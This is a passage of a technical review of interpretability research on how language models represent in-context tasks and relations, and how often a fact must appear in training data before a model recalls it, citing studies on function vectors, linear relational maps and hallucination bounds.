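| Llama 2 70B, shuffled answers | 52% | 97% |
| Llama 2 70B, no demonstrations | 8% | 84% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J on its own almost never completed *When I think of the word "x", it usually means* with the opposite of x, but it did so 68 percent of the time with the antonym vector.

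A defender of the co-occurrence view could explain the result for capitals, because CBOW also adds up vectors, and the contributions of *Paris* and *Tokyo* raise the score of every capital. We could save the sum of those two contributions, add the contribution of *Kenya* and get *Nairobi*.

Antonyms are harder to explain this way. If adding a fixed vector to *hot* gave *cold*, and adding the same vector to *cold* gave *hot*, then adding it twice would change nothing, so the vector would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers instead of pushing the model directly towards certain words. They support this by showing that the vector has much less effect when added in a late layer, and that the output words it favours aren't enough to reconstruct it.

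It is less clear how a model builds such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt.

### Task vectors as weights on known tasks

If a model infers hidden tasks, its hidden state should represent how probable each task is. Yan and colleagues tested this in small transformers, where they could calculate the correct posterior. They used rolls of a biased die, linear regression, and Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. In the first experiments, each network learned only three tasks.

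They define a task vector as the average hidden state over long sequences from one task, minus the average over all tasks. Their prediction for the hidden state $h_t$ after $t$ tokens is

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k} \approx p(\text{task } k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that position, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to one. We can picture a triangle with a task vector at each corner. The hidden state starts near the middle, where each task has a weight of one third, and moves towards a corner as the evidence for one task accumulates.

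This formula fitted the hidden states closely in most layers. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the weights predicted the true posterior with an R² of 0.98, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.16. The fit was worse in the last layers, where the hidden state increasingly encodes the next-token prediction.

Ray and colleagues had also read beliefs about sources from hidden states, but Yan and colleagues then changed them. They replaced the task weights in the hidden state with random ones, left the rest of the state alone, and compared the network's output with the exact average of the tasks' forecasts under the new weights. In the Markov network, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.23 to 0.06. A forecast based only on the task with the largest weight would have left it at 0.09. So the network blends the forecasts of several tasks, as the posterior predictive formula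 requires. When they swapped two corners of the triangle, the divergence was 0.14, which shows that each corner stands for a particular task.

### Separate directions for new tasks

Yan and colleagues then trained networks on three common tasks, which supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which shared the other 10 percent. They tested the networks on new tasks outside both groups. With few minor tasks, the hidden states for new tasks stayed largely within the space spanned by the vectors of the common tasks. The networks predicted new tasks well when trained on many minor tasks, and the hidden states for new tasks then lay in directions almost perpendicular to that space.

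Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are likely to be nearly perpendicular, so near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues therefore suppressed each part of the hidden state and measured what percentage of the benefit from context the network lost. A loss of 100 percent means the context no longer helps, and a loss above 100 percent means the network does worse than it would without the context.

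| Setting | Suppressed part | Benefit lost, common tasks | Benefit lost, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task-vector directions | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | New-task directions | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task-vector directions | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | New-task directions | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task-vector directions | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | New-task directions | 3% | 85% |

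Yan and colleagues found the new-task directions by optimising on data from minor tasks, so we should expect suppressing them to worsen performance on new tasks. The small effect on the common tasks is more informative. Suppressing random directions worsened performance by only 2 to 3 percent. These results strongly support the mixed view for small networks, since one network had both abilities and the researchers could disable either one while largely preserving the other.

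### Networks without a clear task vector

The same researchers also built a case where this account fails. Each task was a string of 20 balanced brackets, scattered in order among random digits. The last few brackets often don't determine what can come next, because a closing bracket may match one that opened much earlier. A small transformer learned to predict these sequences almost as well as possible. But where the next bracket depended on a distant one, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the model's hidden states.

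The network tracked the entire bracket sequence so far, which explained all but about 3 percent of the variation. A count of open brackets left 58 to 84 percent unexplained. The hidden state never settles on an average for each task, so there is no task vector in Yan and colleagues' sense. The geometry did hold in Markov chains that depend on up to ten earlier tokens. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text resemble the chains and which resemble the brackets.

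A network can also do an ordinary task without a usable task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on regression problems with new coefficients in every prompt. In a three-layer network, inserting a saved vector into a query without demonstrations reduced the squared error from about 1.2, the level of guessing, to about 0.25, which was somewhat worse than with demonstrations. But Yang, Lin and colleagues found no task vector when the training prompts had a marker between each input and its output, like the arrows in Hendel and colleagues' prompts.

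In deeper networks, information about the task spread over several layers. An eight-layer network could learn from demonstrations, but did little better than guessing when given a saved vector instead. The vectors were often clearest at about the number of demonstrations after which more stopped helping, and became less distinct beyond that. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that rewarded correct answers from the inserted vector alone. This made the vector nearly as useful as the demonstrations if it was in a middle or late layer. Networks trained this way also did as well or better on unfamiliar prompts. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always lead a network to compress the task into one vector, even when the network learns in context.

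Early in training, a language model may make little use of the particular context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, calculated each head's average attention from one token type to another, such as from *was* to *October*, and substituted these averages for the actual attention in three Pythia models. Early in training, the substitution left the loss on real text unchanged. It began to increase the loss at around the time the models learned to continue repeated sequences. The early models therefore behaved much as the co-occurrence view would suggest, although the researchers made the substitution for frequent tokens, and rare ones could behave differently.

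### What can be read from pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 familiar word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and odd variants that the models were unlikely to have seen as tasks, such as turning *cat* into *caT* or *run* into *runrun*. To read the task from the hidden state, they took whichever of five task vectors had the largest weight. This method was about as accurate as guessing after one demonstration, right at least 97 percent of the time after four, and always right after 20. In 11 of the models, the hidden states for the odd variants lay mostly outside the space of the familiar tasks.

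The exception was Google's Gemma-3-4B, the only one of the 12 models that handles images as well as text. It didn't clearly separate the two groups. Its hidden states share a large common component whatever the input, so even ordinary prose overlapped substantially with the task space. Yet it had the highest typical accuracy on the familiar tasks, so good performance doesn't seem to require a clean separation.

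These results come from reading hidden states without changing them, and Yan and colleagues call the evidence observational. Being able to identify a task from a model's hidden states doesn't necessarily mean the model can do the task. In their tests, the task could be identified perfectly from Llama-3-8B's hidden states, but on the median task the model got the first token of the answer right only 8 percent of the time, even with 20 demonstrations. Scoring only the first token may understate the model's ability.

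They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first-person statements typical of a personality, such as a psychopathic one, and treated the personality as the hidden task. With 128 statements, the weight on the correct personality, out of three, rose from 0.33 to 0.95. When a prompt mixed statements from two personalities, 32 statements in total, the weight followed the proportions almost linearly. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a graded belief, though we would expect a posterior over single personalities to favor the more common one much more strongly. Suppose each statement is twice as likely under its own personality as under the other. After 24 statements from one and 8 from the other, the odds in favor of the first would be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1. A weight near three quarters looks more like an average of the statements, although a reasoner that allowed for mixed personalities could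 also give an intermediate weight.

Inserting a vector gives better evidence that the representation causes the model's behavior, but the model might normally rely on other mechanisms as well, and the inserted vector may be stronger than any the model produces itself. Removing the representation is a further test, which Yan and colleagues ran on their small networks but not on the pretrained ones.

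### Heads whose outputs name the task

Two prompts for the same task can get very different results. In one example from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same set of antonyms varied by a factor of four depending on the prompt. To look for a representation of the task that different prompts share, they ran the output of each attention head straight through the model's final step, which converts vectors into scores for words.

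Some attention heads produced words that describe the task. For prompts about capitals, a head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced *cities* and *towns*. For prompts about who makes a product, the same head produced *companies* and *firms*. Other heads produced *opposite* and *reverse* for antonyms. The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies if, for at least 10 percent of the prompts, one or more of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of words for the task. This criterion is lenient, and the researchers describe it as a heuristic.

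The researchers compared instructions, such as *The capital city of Japan is*, with demonstrations, such as *Korea: Seoul; Japan:*. Among prompts that led to correct answers, the two styles shared on average 73 percent of the lexical task heads for a task. To test whether these heads had the same function in both styles, the researchers saved the heads' average outputs from each style and inserted them into the bare prompt *Japan:*. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads accounted for between 10 and 90 percent of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks other parts of the model must account for most of it.

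Yang and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by replacing the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. It also strengthened the right answer in a second group of heads, which retrieve facts about the subject of the question. This suggests that a model may store the correct fact but fail to retrieve it because the task signal is too weak. In a test on code, strengthening the heads for Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python, but strengthening them too much made it only repeat the word *Python*.

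Sometimes a second task competes with the intended one. One prompt paired *Siri* with *Apple* and the missile *Hwasong-6* with *North Korea*, then asked about *Bluesmobile*, the car from a film. The intended task was to name the producer, Dodge, but the model answered *America*. The missile demonstration was ambiguous because North Korea is both its producer and its country. With ambiguous demonstrations like this, the heads for "product to producer" were less active and the heads for "product to country" were more active than with clear ones. Yang and colleagues describe this as initial evidence because they measured the competition here without intervening on it.

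An ideal reasoner should not make this mistake, because Apple isn't a country and only "product to producer" fits both demonstrations. The model seems to have given weight to a task that one demonstration contradicts, as LLaMA 2 may have done with large cities. This could happen if the model adds up the support each demonstration gives a task. Bayes' rule instead multiplies the likelihoods, so a single demonstration that is impossible under a task rules that task out.

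### Heads for the labels and heads for the mapping

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* looks for separate attention heads responsible for the two abilities that Pan and colleagues distinguished. It defines recognition more narrowly, as identifying the set of possible labels, such as *positive* and *negative*.

The method gives each head two scores based on the direction of its output. The recognition score measures how much of the output lies in the small space spanned by the vectors that the model uses to score the labels. The learning score measures how strongly that part of the output favours the correct label over the others. As a simplified example, suppose that the two labels, *positive* and *negative*, correspond to perpendicular directions and *positive* is correct. A head that adds 3 to each label has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score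 of zero. A head that adds 0.5 to *positive* and subtracts 0.5 from *negative* has a recognition score of 0.7 but the highest possible learning score, 1.4.

In tests on seven classification datasets, the researchers then removed the top 3 percent of each kind of head from Llama3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 percent, but most answers were still valid labels. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so that there was no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect.

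In another test, when they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, removing the recognition heads had little effect. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of head are independent. It also suggests that the recognition heads are tied to particular label words. If these heads could identify any set of labels, removing them should have hurt performance here too.

Adding the outputs of the recognition heads to a prompt without demonstrations largely restored classification accuracy. The outputs of the learning heads worked better for writing film reviews with a requested sentiment. So an inserted vector can help partly by indicating what kind of answer to give. In a classification task with two labels, limiting the model's answers to those labels is enough to get about half of them right.

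### Why different methods find different heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both instructions and demonstrations. The two methods shared only 4 of their top 20 attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models, and 7 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models. Yang and colleagues found a 73 percent overlap. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

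Part of the explanation is that the two groups looked for different things. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer, averaged over many tasks, and kept a fixed number. Yang and colleagues selected heads for each task by whether their outputs contained recognisable words. A head's output can contain words for the task without having much effect on the answer, or have a large effect without being readable.

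A head's score also depends on the comparison prompt. To score heads on demonstrations, Davidson and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs into prompts with shuffled answers. These prompts still show what kind of answer is expected, such as a city, so a head that conveyed only this would add little. For instructions, they used comparison prompts such as unrelated text, which don't show the kind of answer, so the same head could score well. An overlap of 4 heads is also more than expected by chance. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share only 0.4 on average.

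Davidson and colleagues found that adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that the two vectors carry different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the gain came from a stronger signal. They also point out that failing to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

Researchers can also choose attention heads without measuring their effect on the answer. Adler and colleagues picked the heads whose output differed most from what average attention would produce, and the resulting function vectors worked about as well as vectors from heads chosen by causal effect. Different selection methods can therefore yield useful task vectors, and a model may also represent the task outside the heads that any one method selects.

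Papers also disagree about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats them as a different mechanism from the heads that supply function vectors. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* finds that induction heads overlap heavily with the heads it identifies as task-recognition heads, and that removing either kind has a similar effect.

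### How often the training data contained the task

These studies vary the prompt far more than they vary how often a task appears in the training data. They change the number of demonstrations, shuffle labels and replace demonstrations with instructions, but the experiments on pretrained models mostly use familiar tasks such as capitals and antonyms. Several also leave out cases where the model fails. Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, and Davidson and colleagues dropped tasks with too few successful prompts. Such filters would exclude a task too rare for the model to have learned. The odd variants that Yan and colleagues used were probably rare, but nobody counted how often they appear in the training data.

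The small networks trained by Yan and colleagues are the exception. The minor tasks shared a fixed 10 percent of the training data, so adding more of them made each one rarer. In the Markov setting, the networks switched from recalling stored tasks to a general method at about 150 minor tasks, when each supplied about 0.07 percent of the data. To separate the number of tasks from their rarity, Yan and colleagues trained a second series with each minor task fixed at 0.16 percent of the data. These networks still relied on recall with 256 minor tasks. In the first series, a network four times as wide switched at about 390 minor tasks, so greater capacity let it store rarer tasks.

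They conclude that the switch depends on the amount of data per task, not the number of tasks, but one of their runs suggests that the number also matters. With 1,024 minor tasks at 0.08 percent each, the network clearly used the general method, while a network in the first series with the same share per task was still close to the switching point.

This supports the prediction that a network stores common tasks and handles rare ones with a general method. But the measure shows which method the network's predictions resemble, not how accurate they are on a particular rare task. These networks also had a general method that could learn any of the tasks from the prompt. By contrast, a language model's task vector for "star to constellation" wouldn't help with *Mira* if the model had never learned that Mira is in Cetus, because demonstrations with other stars don't contain that fact.

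## How often two terms must occur together before a relation is learned

*Mira* and *Cetus* may appear together only a handful of times in the training text, while many better-known stars appear with their constellations far more often. Training on these common pairs might make the rare one easier to learn if the model handles the whole relation with one shared mechanism, but not if it stores every pair separately.

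### One linear map for a whole relation

When a model reads *Miles Davis plays the*, its early and middle layers add information about Miles Davis to the hidden state at the last token of his name. Call this state $s$. The later layers produce the final hidden state $o$ at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts *trumpet*. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple formula could stand in for those later layers, whoever the musician is:

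$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

To find $W$, they measure how much each number in $o$ changes when they nudge each number in $s$, then average these measurements over eight musicians. The vector $b$ is the average of $o - Ws$ over the same eight. The number $\beta$ is usually greater than one, because the averaged $W$ underestimates how much $o$ changes.

They score the map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same most probable token. It compares the map with the model, so a map can be faithful to wrong answers. Causality runs the map backwards. To make the model answer *guitar* for Miles Davis, they take the final state $o'$ of a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and work out how $s$ would have to change:

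$$\Delta s = W^{+}(o' - o)$$

Here $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. Each edit adds $\Delta s$ to the hidden state, and the real model then finishes the computation. Causality is the share of these edits that produce the new answer.

Of the 47 relations they tested, 48 percent had a map that matched the model for most subjects, while others had none. On "company to CEO", no linear method got above 6 percent faithfulness, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The maps also did much worse when applied to the raw input vector for a name, before the early layers had added anything to it. This suggests that $W$ reads out an answer the early layers have already attached to the name, rather than storing a list of who plays what. If so, a shared map can help with Mira only if the model has already attached Cetus to Mira.

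### Counting pairs as training proceeds

Merullo and colleagues investigated why some relations have such a map and others don't. They used the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models because the developers publish the training text and the order in which it was used. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and recorded every training sequence in which two of them appeared together. They could then count how often pairs such as *France* and *Paris* had appeared together by any point in training, and compare these counts with the quality of the "country to capital" map at that point.

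They did this for eight saved versions of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, ranging from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training. They couldn't reconstruct GPT-J's training sequences, so for that model they counted pairs in whole documents. On OLMo the two ways of counting agreed closely, with the document counts slightly higher. They fitted a map for each of 24 factual relations and relied mainly on causality, because a useless map can look faithful when an early model gives the same answer every time.

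Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Above a certain pair count, average causality exceeded 0.9, which the paper treats as nearly perfect.

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
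| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Relations with enough co-occurrences tended to have good maps even in the earliest version, which had gone through only 2 percent of the training text. Long training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the maps.

A good map usually accompanied correct answers, but not always. At one stage, "food to country of origin" had 65 percent causality, although the model answered only 42 percent of the questions correctly. "Star to constellation" had 44 percent causality, and its pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B answered 84 percent of the questions correctly after five demonstrations. This may be because many star names contain the answer. For example, the dataset includes *rho01 Cnc*, and *Cnc* is the standard abbreviation for Cancer.

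Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate the counts from the quality of the maps. For relations left out of the fitting, their estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten about 70 percent of the time. Their estimates of pair counts were barely better than always guessing the average. This is some evidence against the idea that maps mainly reflect pair counts, although these counts were so tightly clustered that the average was hard to beat.

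### Why the thresholds don't apply to single facts

The figure of 1,000 for OLMo-7B is an average over all the pairs in a relation. If one of ten countries appeared with its capital 9,100 times and the other nine appeared with theirs 100 times each, the average would be 1,000, though nine of the pairs were far below it. Causality is also an average, so some pairs can fail even when the score is high.

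How often each name appears on its own can also drive a model's answers, before the model has learned much about what the names refer to. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that in the first 1,000 training steps of a newer model, OLMo-2 1B, answers to questions such as which of two countries is larger mostly followed how often the training text mentioned each country.

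The correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Countries and their capitals often appear together, but they are also famous enough that plenty of other text describes each of them. Either the shared appearances or the other text could explain why "country to capital" has a good map. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions, because that would require retraining models with different counts.

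Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested another explanation on OLMo 3 7B. They gave the model a name in the neutral prompt *{} is known for* and ranked every token in the vocabulary using a linear readout of the model's hidden state, which they called an entity lens. They checked how highly the lens ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a specific relation, such as the capital. The lens is computed without information about the relation, but across 28 relations it predicted faithfulness better than any of the counts.

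| Predictor | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Entity lens | 0.74 |
| Count of the object | 0.57 |
| Count of the pair | 0.46 |
| Count of the subject | 0.14 |

The pair count comes third here but came first for Merullo and colleagues. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Rohweder and colleagues predicted faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents and tested a finished model. They argue, also from correlational evidence, that a relation looks linear when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. Pair counts could still matter on this account, because reading *Paris* near *France* many times would plausibly make *Paris* prominent.

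They also found problems with the scoring, which is based only on the first token of an answer. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with *University* for 54 of 91 people, and a map that also produced *University* counted as faithful. Two relations about years at first scored a perfect 1.00 only because the model and the map both began with a space, and after a correction they scored 0.74 and 0.79. Hernandez and colleagues also scored only first tokens, and Merullo and colleagues adopted their scores, so relations whose answers start alike may be less linear than those scores suggest.

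### What carries over to rare pairs

Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for the capital and the largest city of 31 countries where the two differ. It got both right for 22 countries. For each of the other nine, it gave the same city for both, and in eight cases that city was the capital. LLaMA 2 had seemed biased towards large cities instead.

They then fitted a linear map on the 22 countries for which the model had given the right capital. The map produced the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the standard dataset, but for only five of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. A gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence. The errors look like strong associations: Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, Geneva for Switzerland, or the country's own name. Since the model answered correctly for all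 22, it must have produced some of the rarer capitals in a way that the shared map doesn't capture.

The same experiment shows that the capitals and largest-city maps share their subject part. A map combining the constant part $b$ from the capitals map with the subject part $\beta W s$ from the largest-city map still produced 12 capitals, as many as the intact capitals map, while the constant alone produced none. The constant seems to specify the relation, somewhat as a task vector does, and the subject part supplies what the model has learned about the country.

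A more extreme test is to ask about things that don't exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, invented subjects for 15 relations and asked four models trained to follow instructions 200 questions about each relation. One model placed the invented star *Bolo-03459* in Scorpius. The more linear a relation was, the more often models answered instead of saying they didn't know, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Linearity also predicted the kind of mistake models made about real subjects. On highly linear relations, wrong answers tended to be of the right type, such as a real company for the maker of a product, while on less linear ones, such as "person to father", models often made up people.

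These are correlations across relations that differ in many ways. A constellation is easier to guess than a father, for example, and Lu and colleagues could only partly control for this. But both studies suggest that a model can use the shared structure to work out what kind of answer to give for an unfamiliar name. The particular answer has to come from what the model has learned about that name. Lu and colleagues speculate that linear relations may also need fewer examples per fact, which would help with rare pairs, but they leave that for future work.

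### How many exposures a single fact needs

Researchers had linked co-occurrence counts to recall before anyone compared the counts with linear maps. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with few documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

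To test for cause and effect, they also picked trivia questions across the range of counts, deleted every document that mentioned both names, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that used to have many documents, and little on the others, which the original model had mostly got wrong. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but deleting a whole document also removes everything else it says about Dante and about Florence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the two names appearing together.

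Frequent pairings can also cause errors. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that models tend to prefer a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. In their hypothetical example, a model gives Toronto as the capital of Canada because *Toronto* appears with *Canada* more often than *Ottawa* does. Further training on facts whose terms rarely appear together taught models those facts but did little for other rare facts.

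Newer studies train models on text in which they can count facts more carefully. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted sentences that contained both names. The models chose the right answer from a list for 26 to 33 percent of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and for 79 to 89 percent of the others. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve for the probability of a correct answer after $x$ exposures:

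$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a model learns more from each exposure. For the best model, $\alpha$ was 0.12, so the curve gives an accuracy of 12 percent with no exposures, 34 percent after 10, 49 percent after 100 and 62 percent after 1,000. The curve has no threshold, but it underestimates accuracy on common facts. It gives only 78 percent at 100,000 exposures, whereas this model got 85 percent right on facts with at least 1,024 exposures.

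Sentences that contain both names don't always state the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of their documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing facts and controlling how often the training text states them. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) did this with models of 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that studies of natural text find slower learning because they probably count many mentions that don't state the fact.

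For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as *the team*, and trained models with up to a billion parameters on the labelled text. The number of passages that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer predicted recall better than the count for either one, or than how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. But this number was far from decisive. Between saved versions, the largest model learned some facts that it had been trained on only 1 to 10 times (8 percent) and forgot some that it had been trained on more than 1,000 times (5.2 percent). Among common facts, those it got right were somewhat more likely to come from passages that named both subject and answer explicitly.

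Gottesman and colleagues also put false statements in the prompt, such as *The capital of France is Rome*, and then asked for the capital. The model was more likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had seldom appeared together in training. A statement in the prompt can thus easily override a weakly learned fact, and it should also be able to supply a rare fact that the model lacks.

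### Words that go together and facts a model can use

A model can learn that *France* and *Paris* occur together without learning how they are related. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tried to separate the two. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and made each capital famous for an animal. They then further trained several pretrained models on these facts, written in one of two forms. The narrative form states the fact directly, as in *The capital city of Andoria is Copperton*. The referencing form gives several cities different colours, with Copperton in green, and then states that the capital of Andoria is green. Each city appears with Andoria equally often, so the model can't use co-occurrence counts to identify the capital.

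They then compared two ratios of probabilities:

$$\frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital is})}{p(\text{another city} \mid \text{the capital is})} \qquad \frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital is})}{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{the capital is not})}$$

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. After narrative training, the first ratio was high but the second was close to 1, meaning the models were about as likely to write *Copperton* after *is not* as after *is*. After referencing training, both ratios were high. The table shows LLaMA 3 8B's results on questions about the new facts.

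| Question | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with four options | 58% | 99% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 53% | 98% |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65% | 84% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 39% | 93% |

The two kinds of learning also changed different parts of the network. When the researchers undid the changes in the middle layers, the narrative-trained models could no longer answer the simple question. Their performance on the multiple-choice question depended on the lowest third of the layers. After referencing training, performance on every question tested this way also depended on the lowest third.

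Adding twenty facts to a finished model is very different from ordinary training, in which a common fact appears in many contexts. The puzzles also give a model practice at linking two sentences, which could itself help with the last question in the table. But the results show that a model can score perfectly on simple recall of a fact it can hardly use. Most of the studies that relate counts to recall test only simple recall.

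### Facts seen only once

Some facts appear only once in the training text, or never. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for such cases, using an old method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose we have read ten statements about birthdays: four about Ada, three about Ben, and one each about Cleo, Dev and Eva. If we set aside one of the ten at random, there is a 30 percent chance that the other nine don't mention the person it is about. We should therefore expect roughly a 30 percent chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If we guess that person's birthday, we will be right about once in 365 times.

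Kalai and colleagues call the share of training statements that are the only one of their kind the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. For birthdays, they prove that with at least 99 percent probability

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training statements, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million statements, of which 20 million are singletons, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18 percent for a well-calibrated model. With only 10,000 statements, the third term is 0.90 and the formula tells us nothing.

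A model that answered *I don't know* about every stranger would have an error rate of zero, but its $\delta$ would be at least 0.18, because it would give confident dates less often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that next-token training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can move $\delta$ away from zero again. The proof also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text has no errors, that people come up in users' questions in the same proportions as in the training text, and that no pattern links one answer to another.

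In this result, the facts seen once (singletons) serve only to estimate how many facts the model never saw, so the result does not show that models get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some learning method can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, but only by remembering nearly everything it has read, including the singletons. Real networks may need hundreds of exposures to learn a fact, so their error rates can be much higher than this minimum.

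For example, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper with a similar bound, points out that article titles usually appear many times, so a model has no statistical reason to invent them. But *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 academic references and found that recall depended heavily on how common the topic was in the training data. Topic frequency and model size together explained 60 percent of the variation among 16 of the models. Many of these errors must therefore come from how networks learn and store facts.

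Shared structure can help a model with a missing fact only if facts of that kind follow a pattern. A model that has forgotten a country's capital can guess its largest city and will often be right, and it can infer a star's constellation from the name *rho01 Cnc*, because "Cnc" is the abbreviation for Cancer. It cannot infer a person's birthday this way, because birthdays fit the assumption that there is no pattern.

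## Whether a learned rule holds for rare words and unusual variants

Copying a sequence, decoding a cipher and making a verb agree with its subject all follow rules, unlike recalling a birthday. A model that has learned such a rule should be able to apply it to any material. If a model's accuracy drops on rare words or unusual variants of a familiar task, either it learned something narrower than the rule or something interferes when it applies the rule.

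### Copying rare tokens

Niu and colleagues ran their copying test 1,000 times on each model in the Pythia family. When the test used common English words, and the repeated sequence and the filler were each ten tokens long, the 70-million-parameter model copied correctly 5 percent of the time and the 160-million-parameter model 52 percent. Every model with 410 million parameters or more scored at least 98.6 percent. Because the sequences were random, the models can't have memorized them, and co-occurrence counts are little help in predicting them.

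Niu and colleagues then varied how common the tokens were. Counting every token in the training text would have taken too much computing power, so they estimated frequency from each token's position in the list used by the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This list begins with single characters and grows by repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair into a new entry, so earlier entries tend to be more common. They drew tokens from successive blocks of 1,000 entries, and accuracy fell as they moved down the list. The correlation between accuracy and list position was −0.70 in the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The researchers take this as evidence against an earlier claim by Olsson and colleagues that models copy in this way whatever the tokens are.

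A correlation measures how regular the decline is but not how steep it is. List position is also an imperfect measure of a token's frequency. Niu and colleagues point out that developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they train the model on. A fragment can also enter the list early but seldom occur by itself, because later merges absorb it into longer tokens. In Niu and colleagues' results, the common English words did better than every block of the list, including the first, whose tokens should be the most common. Something besides frequency, perhaps whether a token is a whole word, must also affect copying.

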